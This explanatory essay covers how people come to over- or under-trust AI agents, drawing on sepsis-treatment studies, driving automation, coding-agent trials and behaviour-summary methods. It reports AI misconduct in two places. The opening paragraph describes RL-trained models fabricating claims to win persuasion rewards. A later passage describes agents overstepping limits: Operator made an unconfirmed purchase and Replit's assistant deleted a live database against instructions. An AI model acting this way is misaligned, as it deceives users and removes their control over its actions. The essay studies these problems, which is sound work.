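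Reinforcement learning can teach models to fabricate claims when it rewards only persuasion. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which rewarded two small models solely for changing a listener's beliefs. With a listener configured to be stubborn, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. In debate games based on Old Bailey trials, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also invented more claims in games about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of their training. Commercial training mixes many rewards, including automatic checks of correctness, so the effect there is probably smaller.

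One proposed remedy is to collect feedback after people have seen where a model's advice leads. *RLHS* (2025) does this by simulating the consequences of following the advice. A customer who has bought the wrong camera on an assistant's recommendation will rate the conversation differently than they would have right after it ended. The method helps only to the extent that the simulated consequences are realistic. For agents that act over many steps, the overall evidence suggests that user approval or a high popularity ranking is a weak sign of competence if the developer has trained the agent to win approval.

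### What would correct each error

| Cause | Usual direction | Information that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides regions of failure | Over on hard cases, under on easy ones | Success rates by type of situation, from repeated runs |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Over | Results in situations that separate the intended goal from its stand-ins |
| Weakness to deliberate attack | Over, where opponents choose the situation | Results against attackers trained on this version of the agent |
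| Similar agents behave differently | Either | Tests of this exact version, including its rate of cheating |
| One performance taken for general competence | Mostly over | A list of related tasks on which the agent fails |
| Automation bias | Over | Independent checks of cases in which the agent raised no alarm |
| Extra weight on early results | Either | The full record, with the dates of updates |
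| Overreaction to a visible error | Under | The error rate beside that of the person who would take over |
| Sound but unfamiliar actions | Mostly under | What happens when the agent continues from the same state |
| Training on human approval | Over | Accuracy checked against known answers, separately from approval |

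## What does misplaced trust cost when agents are in use?

A wrong belief about an agent does harm only when it changes what people do. A user who trusts an agent too much may let it take a wrong action, while a user who trusts it too little may block a correct action or spend hours on unnecessary checks. People who leave a task to an agent for long enough may also lose the skill to do it, even if the agent deserved their trust.

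To blame a loss on misplaced trust, an investigator has to show that a user with accurate beliefs about the agent would have acted differently, and that this would have reduced the loss. Losses from faults that no user could have noticed in time don't meet this test.

### Treatment advice for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive care doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody knows the best doses for a given patient. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, learned a dosing policy by reinforcement learning from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later.

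The AI Clinician's developers never claimed that doctors could safely follow it. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described it as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, because they had tested it only on past records. Such a test gives most weight to patients whose doctors chose what the policy would have chosen. When doctors did something else, the records provide little evidence of whether they or the policy were right. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. For example, a doctor may give more of a drug because the patient looks grey, which the database does not record.

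Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in real time in four British intensive care units. A copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists the study's status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023. There is therefore no good evidence that trust or distrust in the AI Clinician has harmed a patient, and what is known about the harms of misplaced trust comes from experiments.

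The AI Clinician looks reasonably safe on past records. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. Doctors had made 21,489 of these in about 984,000 decisions, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. A version retrained with penalties for such decisions would have made 18,929, or 12 per cent fewer than the doctors. That is a modest advantage, and the doctors may sometimes have had good reasons that the records don't show.

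### What doctors did with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for four past patients each, showing them its advice for three. The researchers picked cases in which its advice differed from what most doctors had done. Clinicians chose the recommended treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when they couldn't see the recommendation. Seven ignored the advice throughout, and only two accepted some part of it every time. The largest group, of twelve, took some parts and rejected others, for instance by giving the fluids and holding back the vasopressor.

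We can't say that the seven clinicians who ignored the system trusted it too little, because nobody knows whether its advice was better than their own judgment. Some of their objections were sound. They pointed out that, unlike the system, they could examine a patient at the bedside, and that some of its fluid doses were far smaller than any they would order. Clinicians who mix the system's plan with their own also take a risk, because a good score for the AI Clinician's policy on past records is no evidence that a mixture works. Clinicians chose the treatment favoured by a majority of the senior doctors 50 per cent of the time with the advice on the screen and 63 per cent of the time without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

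Doctors' general opinion of AI also poorly predicted how much they used it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. When doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, the fluid doses they prescribed differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those prescribed for the same patients without it. Doctors who were more positive about AI beforehand did not follow its suggestions significantly more closely.

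Measuring harm requires advice known to be bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a display of dosing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the study is an analogy for the use of a learned policy. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses. When asked whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the drugs automatically, doctors said they would for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones.

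Which error does more harm overall depends on how often the advice is unsafe. Suppose 50 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. They would accept 8 or 9 unsafe recommendations and reject about 275 safe ones. With about thirty mistaken rejections for every dangerous acceptance, the acceptances would do more harm overall only if each were more than thirty times as harmful. That is quite possible in intensive care, since an extreme dose can kill, while a doctor who rejects a safe recommendation usually has a decent plan of their own. Doctors might also catch a smaller share of unsafe doses if such doses came up less often than in the simulation.

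Less obvious errors are harder to catch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a language model gave physicians reading medical images wrong diagnoses with faulty explanations. The physicians followed the wrong diagnosis 80 per cent of the time when it came in a list of possible diagnoses, but about 31 per cent of the time when the model gave its standard answer. This too is an analogy, because the model gave single answers and did not act over many steps.

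### When the advice is worst where doctors want it most

The largest and most encouraging of these experiments comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). It tested a model that uses similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under twelve treatments, then recommends the one with the lowest risk. The model was not trained by reinforcement learning, but it gives the same kind of advice as the AI Clinician. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than the doctors' choices, but in two of four groups of complex cases the advantage shrank significantly and may have reversed.

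The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and had five sepsis experts grade every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions by physicians | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
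| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

If the physicians had always followed the single recommendation, they would have made about 15 fewer optimal decisions in every 100 than they did unaided. They avoided that loss, mainly by choosing treatments close to a poor recommendation instead of the recommendation itself. Their apparent gain of nine points over unaided decisions could be due to chance. They were drawn to the exact treatment the system recommended about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good, so they had not simply learned to tell good advice from bad.

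This model's performance is good on ordinary cases and doubtful on complicated ones, but some clinicians may believe the reverse. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who were shown a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps and more open to it for complex decisions. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that doctors want help most where they are unsure. These are often the cases with the least consistent records for a model to learn from.

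Standard measures could mislead a hospital about a faulty model before any doctor used it. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) raised the level of lactate, a warning sign in septic shock, in patients' records and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises, but a model trained to imitate doctors recommended about 15 per cent less treatment at moderate to high levels. Ren and Liao think it had learned this from dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment to keep them comfortable. A second model, which learned from reward, increased treatment by about 10 per cent, yet the faulty model scored better on both standard measures.

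A hospital that bought the faulty model because of those scores would have trusted it too much, but the error would have come from the scores. A doctor at the bedside might still notice the fault, because the model's advice contradicts the guidelines. Eight of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study expected the AI to follow the guidelines. That expectation protects patients from this sort of error, but it would also lead doctors to reject a policy that was better than the guidelines.

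### Drivers who stopped watching

Driving automation has been involved in real deaths and injuries, though most of the systems are only analogous to reinforcement learning agents. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. As far as Tesla has described it, Autopilot in the years in question combined neural networks trained on labelled images with driving rules written largely by engineers.

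NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes (The Washington Times, 2024) before closing its long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 78 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

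Those five seconds are the best evidence that the drivers' behaviour mattered. A car at 100 km/h travels about 139 metres in five seconds, but an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road can stop in roughly 100 metres. So in many of these crashes, an attentive driver could have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

It is harder to show that the drivers weren't watching because they believed the car could handle the driving. People also crash while distracted in ordinary cars, and investigators could not interview the drivers who had died. Surveys do make misplaced trust a plausible explanation. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, asked regular users of three driver-assistance systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. None of the systems could drive unsupervised,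 but 53 per cent of General Motors' Super Cruise users said yes, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users.

NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design, because the system did little to keep drivers engaged and could be used in conditions it handled badly. The design matters for the remedy because automation bias can lead even a driver who understands the car's abilities to stop watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. The crash count can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, since it leaves out the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

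### Riders who stay away

Driverless taxis may have the opposite problem. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, has published research on combining imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, but the public doesn't know how much of its working system was trained that way.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (relayed in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and advises some caution because of the method (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

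This is the company's own analysis, but an independent one reached a similar conclusion. The IIHS compared crashes over roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. This is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the data would have to contain very large errors to erase a threefold difference.

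Public trust was far lower than these results suggest. In a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in early 2025, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to. The survey came before the 2026 crash analyses and asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so some may have had a worse system in mind. It also didn't ask how likely respondents thought a crash was.

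Refusing to ride in a driverless taxi makes any one person only slightly less safe. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Someone who travels 1,000 miles a year by taxi and always picks a human driver would be in one extra injury crash about every 320 years. If all passengers in a city made that choice and together traveled 100 million miles a year by taxi, there would be about 310 more injury crashes a year. Both estimates assume that taxi drivers crash as often as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison. Not every refusal comes from a mistaken belief, since a passenger may prefer a human driver or find one cheaper.

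### Software developers who thought they were faster

Language-model agents are the only case here in which researchers have measured both how much users believed they benefited and how much they actually did. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Most developers used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude models, which were trained mainly on text and partly by reinforcement learning.

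Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. It increased that time by 19 per cent, but afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20 per cent.

Developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI, so the trial is good evidence that AI slowed them down. It is weaker evidence that overtrust was the reason. Developers could choose not to use the tools even when allowed to, and someone who had known about the delay might well have done so. But some may have found the work less tiring with AI and thought the extra time worth it. Much of the lost time went on checking the AI's work, since the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent time reading, testing and discarding the rest.

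METR's newer estimates no longer show the slowdown. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the original trial were taking an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited developers the estimated saving was 4 per cent. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The 2025 trial still shows that skilled people misjudged whether AI was speeding up or slowing down their own daily work.

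### Approving, interrupting and cleaning up

Many coding agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. Users may have trusted the agent too much, or they may have been right to approve so many requests if at least 93 per cent of the requested actions were fine. Finding out would require checking whether the harmful requests were among the 7 per cent that users refused.

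The figure implies that a user reads about fourteen requests for every one they turn down. Reviewing those fourteen takes just over a minute at five seconds each, but nearly half an hour if each takes two minutes to understand properly. Few people will keep that up for long, and the rest will start approving requests without reading them.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users apparently stopped checking each step and intervened when something looked wrong. Their trust may be better calibrated, or they may only be more comfortable with the agent,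 and this approach works only if problems become visible before they do damage.

Rabanser and colleagues list two incidents from 2025 in which agents went beyond what their users had allowed. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, made a purchase without asking the user for the required confirmation, so closer attention to requests for approval would not have prevented it. The software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Reading its requests more carefully might not have helped there either, but an owner who expected an agent to disobey now and then could have kept it away from the live database when deciding what it could access.

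### Losing the skill to step in

Even well-placed trust can lead users to lose skill. Evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI that highlights possible growths on a screen. The AI learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement learning, so this is again an analogy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

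*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar harm among people who were still learning. In its randomised experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The quiz came soon after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasts.

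Losing skill also changes how much a user should trust an agent. As with the robot and the wine glass, an agent can be worth using at a lower success rate when its user is worse at the task. A doctor who misses more growths has better reason to rely on the AI, and relying on it more gives the doctor less practice without it. The doctor's trust could match the AI's competence exactly at every stage, even as fewer people were able to notice its mistakes.

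## Can a short selection of important moments show how good an agent is?

Users could avoid some of these losses if they knew in advance which situations an agent handles well. They usually find out by watching it work, which is slow. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) suggests that a passenger might need hours or even days in a self-driving car to get a sense of how it drives and what it can handle.

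A behaviour summary is meant to shorten this period. It is a short video or a set of still scenes that shows the agent in a few situations a program has picked as important. Most tests date from 2018 to 2021, and nearly all used agents trained by reinforcement learning to play simple games.

### What average scores and long footage leave out

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle, and may discover one only when it is too late to recover.

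Long footage of an agent may show how good it is, but viewers can easily miss the important moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that much of what an agent does is dull, such as sitting in traffic for an hour, and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. Showing random clips doesn't help much. Suppose a car meets a dangerous kind of junction once in 2,000 steps, and a viewer sees five random clips of 40 steps each. The chance that at least one clip includes such a junction is only about 10 per cent.

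Ordinary footage can also make a fragile agent look sound. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent depended on "hint" pixels the researchers had added to its screen, so it would do badly without them. On video the two agents played almost identically. Fifteen students thought the dependent agent had the more robust strategy, eleven chose the other one, and five couldn't tell. The sample is too small to show that the video misled the students, but it clearly didn't help them identify the more robust agent.

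### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. A driver choosing between two streets that lead to the same place at about the same time has little at stake, while a driver about to miss a motorway exit has more. The program measures this with Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here I(s) is the importance of state s, and the maximum and minimum run over all the actions a available there. With the settings from the experiments, the program works as follows:

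1. It runs the trained agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. It calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, it adds the new state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only if its importance exceeds the lowest in the summary, and drops the clip with that lowest score.
4. It lets the game continue for ten more steps and then saves the last 40 as a clip, so viewers see what led up to the important moment and what followed.
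5. It considers no new state until about 50 steps have passed, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

The finished video covers 200 steps. Because of the gap between clips, a state that scores 17 can exclude one that scores 20 and comes 30 steps later.

The five most important states may also be nearly the same. If escaping from ghosts matters most in Pac-Man, all five clips may show narrow escapes. Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

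Suppose a summary contains four clips of escapes, with scores of 20, 19, 18 and 17, and one clip of Pac-Man eating a power pill, with a score of 9. The program then finds another escape, with a score of 18.5. The basic version drops the power-pill clip because it has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the escape it most resembles and keeps the one with the higher score, so the power-pill clip stays.

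### Critical states

Huang and colleagues define a critical state as one in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. They measure this in two ways, one of which needs only the policy's probabilities of acting. It uses their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

A state counts as critical if the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in that state is below a chosen threshold. With four actions, the entropy is 1.39 if the policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and 0.17 if it gives one action 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

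Ordinary training may produce a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given state, even where the choice hardly matters. Every state then looks critical, which makes this measure useless. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy acts at random where the choice of action has little effect on the task reward and decisively where it has a large effect.

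Their other measure subtracts the average Q-value of all the actions from the highest one, which gives the expected loss from taking one random action. They found this measure more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to collect the randomness bonus in ways unrelated to the task.

Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the most critical tenth. To avoid showing viewers the same scene repeatedly, they sorted these states into ten groups based on how similar the neural network's internal descriptions of them were. They then showed viewers the most critical state from each group.

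### How the formula changes what viewers see

The choice of formula can change which moment ranks as most important. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) measures importance by the gap between the best action and the second best. The table below compares this measure with the two based on Q-values.

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
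|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One good action | 12, 3, 2, −5 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| One disastrous action | 5, 5, 4, −15 | 20 | 5.25 | 0 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the state with one disastrous action highest, while the other two measures favour the state with one good action. A viewer learns more about an agent's skill from the second state, because an agent that picked actions at random would find the good action only one time in four, but would avoid the disaster three times in four.

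Best minus worst also depends on which actions the designers include. Suppose they add a fifth action, worth −40 in all three states, that no sensible agent would take. The scores become 50, 52 and 45, so the state with little at stake is now almost at the top. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, since the agent will never consider the worst one.

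Huber and colleagues ran into this problem with the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. Two of their three agents clearly avoided some actions, so they had learned little about those actions' values, and the lowest Q-value could be almost arbitrary. Using the gap between the two highest Q-values avoids this problem, but it can miss important moments when two actions have the same effect, as "left" and "up-left" do in many Atari states. If both save Ms. Pac-Man and the other seven actions kill her, the gap is about zero and the moment counts as unimportant.

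All three formulas measure the agent's estimate of how much its choice matters. They don't measure whether it chooses well, so viewers have to judge that from what happens in the clip.

### Choosing between Pac-Man players

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that had learned Ms. Pac-Man by reinforcement learning. These simple agents represented the game with seven features and didn't use a neural network. The weakest had trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the second had trained for 400 games and averaged 2,732, and the strongest had trained for 2,000 games and averaged 3,826.

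Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The first experiment had 40 participants and used three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play, which are similar to what someone would see by watching from the start until time ran out.

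With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high as with the first clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people were right half the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 70 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

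The first clips were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir think this is because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, which viewers saw as reckless.

The second experiment, with 48 new people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct choice | Where it applied |
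|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 | All pairs of agents |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | All pairs of agents |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 | Only the two weakest agents |

The reasons people gave for their choices show a weakness in this result. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, many chose the 400-game agent over the 200-game agent because one clip showed the 200-game agent being eaten by a ghost. Pac-Man games normally end that way, so the 400-game agent was presumably eaten too, just not in its five clips. These viewers correctly chose the stronger agent, but with different clips the same reasoning could have led them to choose the weaker one.

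People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did at comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did about the weakest and strongest agents, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short video is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

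Huber and colleagues showed that the method also works for agents that use neural networks. They trained three Atari Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, including one rewarded only for eating power pills, and recruited 133 people. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries picked the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, while those who saw random clips averaged 1.63, barely above the 1.5 expected from guessing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewers were also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. When the videos also had coloured overlays showing what the agent attended to, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV gave people a smaller advantage at picking the better agent, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

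These are good results for somebody who has to choose between agents, but ranking agents correctly is not the same as calibrated trust.

### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration by asking people when they would take control. They expected the agent's critical states to help users decide what to do in situations the users themselves considered critical. A user should leave the agent in control if the summary showed it acting correctly in similar situations, and take control if nothing similar appeared among its critical states, because the agent may not treat its choice there as important.

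Their first study used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The researchers chose the critical states themselves, instead of taking them from a trained policy, so that each set would contain at most one planned error. One set was entirely correct, and another showed the paddle making a wrong move. A third left out the states in which the paddle must quickly move up. Two more included states that aren't critical. The researchers divided 72 people among these five sets and a sixth condition, in which people read only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time.

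People who saw the agent make the wrong move gave significantly lower ratings for trust and for willingness to use it, and thought it needed more help. Leaving out an important kind of state did not lower the ratings. People who saw the incomplete set or the superfluous states tended to say they would take over more often, but this could easily have been due to chance.

Almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour still said they would take over when the ball was close to the paddle, even though they had watched the policy handle similar moments properly. That is only five or six people, since each condition had about twelve. The summary may have failed to reassure them, or some may have had more confidence in their own skill at Pong. They also risked nothing by saying they would step in, because they weren't playing.

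The main study used two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to steer a car on a simulated motorway. The first had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 steps. The second had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the first handled. Sixty people each saw both networks in either ten critical states, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. They rated their trust in each network, then looked at nine traffic scenes and rated how likely they would be to take control.

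| Measure | Result for people who saw critical states |
|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Higher for the better policy, but the difference was not significant |
| Agreement with the policy's critical states | Significantly higher for the better policy (p = 0.01) |
| Willingness to take over | Significantly higher for the worse policy (p = 0.001) |

People who saw random states or ordinary driving were not significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy. The take-over result is the best evidence that critical states affect reliance in the right direction, even though people's trust ratings hardly reflected this effect.

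It still doesn't show calibrated trust. The significant result combines answers from the seven critical scenes, and the worse policy failed in at least two of them that the better one handled. A well-calibrated user would take over only in the scenes where the policy fails. A combined score can't distinguish this user from one who is slightly more nervous about the worse policy in every scene. The worse policy also crashed only about 9 per cent more often per step, so a user who trusted it far less in general would have been wrong.

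### Moments the agent doesn't recognise

The most serious objection to these methods is that they rely on the agent's own Q-values to identify important moments. In the earlier example of a pedestrian on a crossing, a competent driving agent's Q-values for braking and driving on are 92 points apart, so the summary will probably include the scene. For a poorly trained agent that hasn't learned to avoid pedestrians, the gap might be only 0.5, as with the amber light on an empty road, and the program would then leave out the one scene that would have alerted the user to the problem.

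This could happen even with an agent as strong as the Go program KataGo. A summary based on KataGo's own estimates would probably skip the moves where it overlooked a ring attack.

This problem may have appeared in the Pac-Man experiments, where people found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than other clips only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents may have had less accurate Q-values and so produced worse summaries, but they also point out that weak agents have fewer skills to show.

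Amir and Amir propose, but don't test, combining the importance scores of several agents. A scene would then enter the poor driver's summary if it scored as critical for better drivers. This would help less when all the agents have the same blind spot, as several Go programs did with ring attacks. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, also uses a second policy, explaining an agent by comparing its actions with a baseline policy's at automatically chosen points.

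A better importance score can't add situations that never came up in the recorded runs. A summary of the CoinRun agent's training levels, for example, would give viewers no sign that the agent runs past the coin when somebody moves it.

The formulas are also hard to apply to language-model agents, which usually have no Q-value for each possible action. An entropy score can be calculated for each piece of text from the model's probabilities, but a low score may only mean that there is one natural next word grammatically. Amir and Amir note that video suits robots and cars better than virtual agents such as personal assistants, whose states would have to be shown in another way.

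### Noticing what isn't there

Huang and colleagues answer the objection about unrecognised moments by arguing that users can take an omission as a warning. If a car treats red lights and occupied pedestrian crossings as critical but shows nothing about people crossing elsewhere, it may not have learned to stop for them. A passenger who notices this will be ready to brake.

This puts the burden on the user, as they acknowledge. The passenger has to know the task well, think of situations the summary left out, and guess whether the agent would handle them like the ones shown. The Pong results suggest that people don't do this reliably even in a very simple game.

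A summary can also leave out situations the agent has learned about. If a situation comes up once in 20,000 steps on average, a recording of 10,000 steps will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. Limiting the summary to one state from each of ten groups leaves out other states. Users who take every omission as a gap in the agent's learning will trust the agent too little, and those who don't think about omissions may trust it too much.

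In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. One agent lost 10,000 points whenever it drowned, twice what it could earn by reaching the other side. It learned never to enter the river, and in 2,000 test games it never finished the first level.

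None of the summaries conveyed this agent's problem well. Viewers tended to think it needed practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. Its clips couldn't show it failing at the river because it never tried to cross it. The researchers also scored viewers' answers against the number of deaths in each part of the game. The agent never died in the river, so a viewer who rightly said it needed practice there was marked wrong.

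### Rare events and flattering clips

A summary of important moments shows rare events far more often than they happen. If an agent crashes in one game out of fifty and the crash fills one of five clips, a viewer may conclude that it crashes in a fifth of its games. A summary can also make an agent look safer than it is. If an agent usually gets through its most dangerous moments and all five clips show narrow escapes, the viewer may conclude that it always escapes.

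Sequeira and Gervasio tested how the choice of clips affects such judgements. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who thought they were watching human players. The study included the agent that avoided water, a strong agent, and a hesitant one that detected cars from so far away that it often ran out of moves. They compared eleven kinds of summary, though not HIGHLIGHTS itself, and measured how far viewers' answers were from the agents' real performance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch).

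| Clips shown | Where the strong agent needs practice | Where the hesitant agent needs practice | Which agents reach higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments only | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Unfavourable moments only | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Half favourable, half unfavourable | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Half common, half rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| One of each of six types | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

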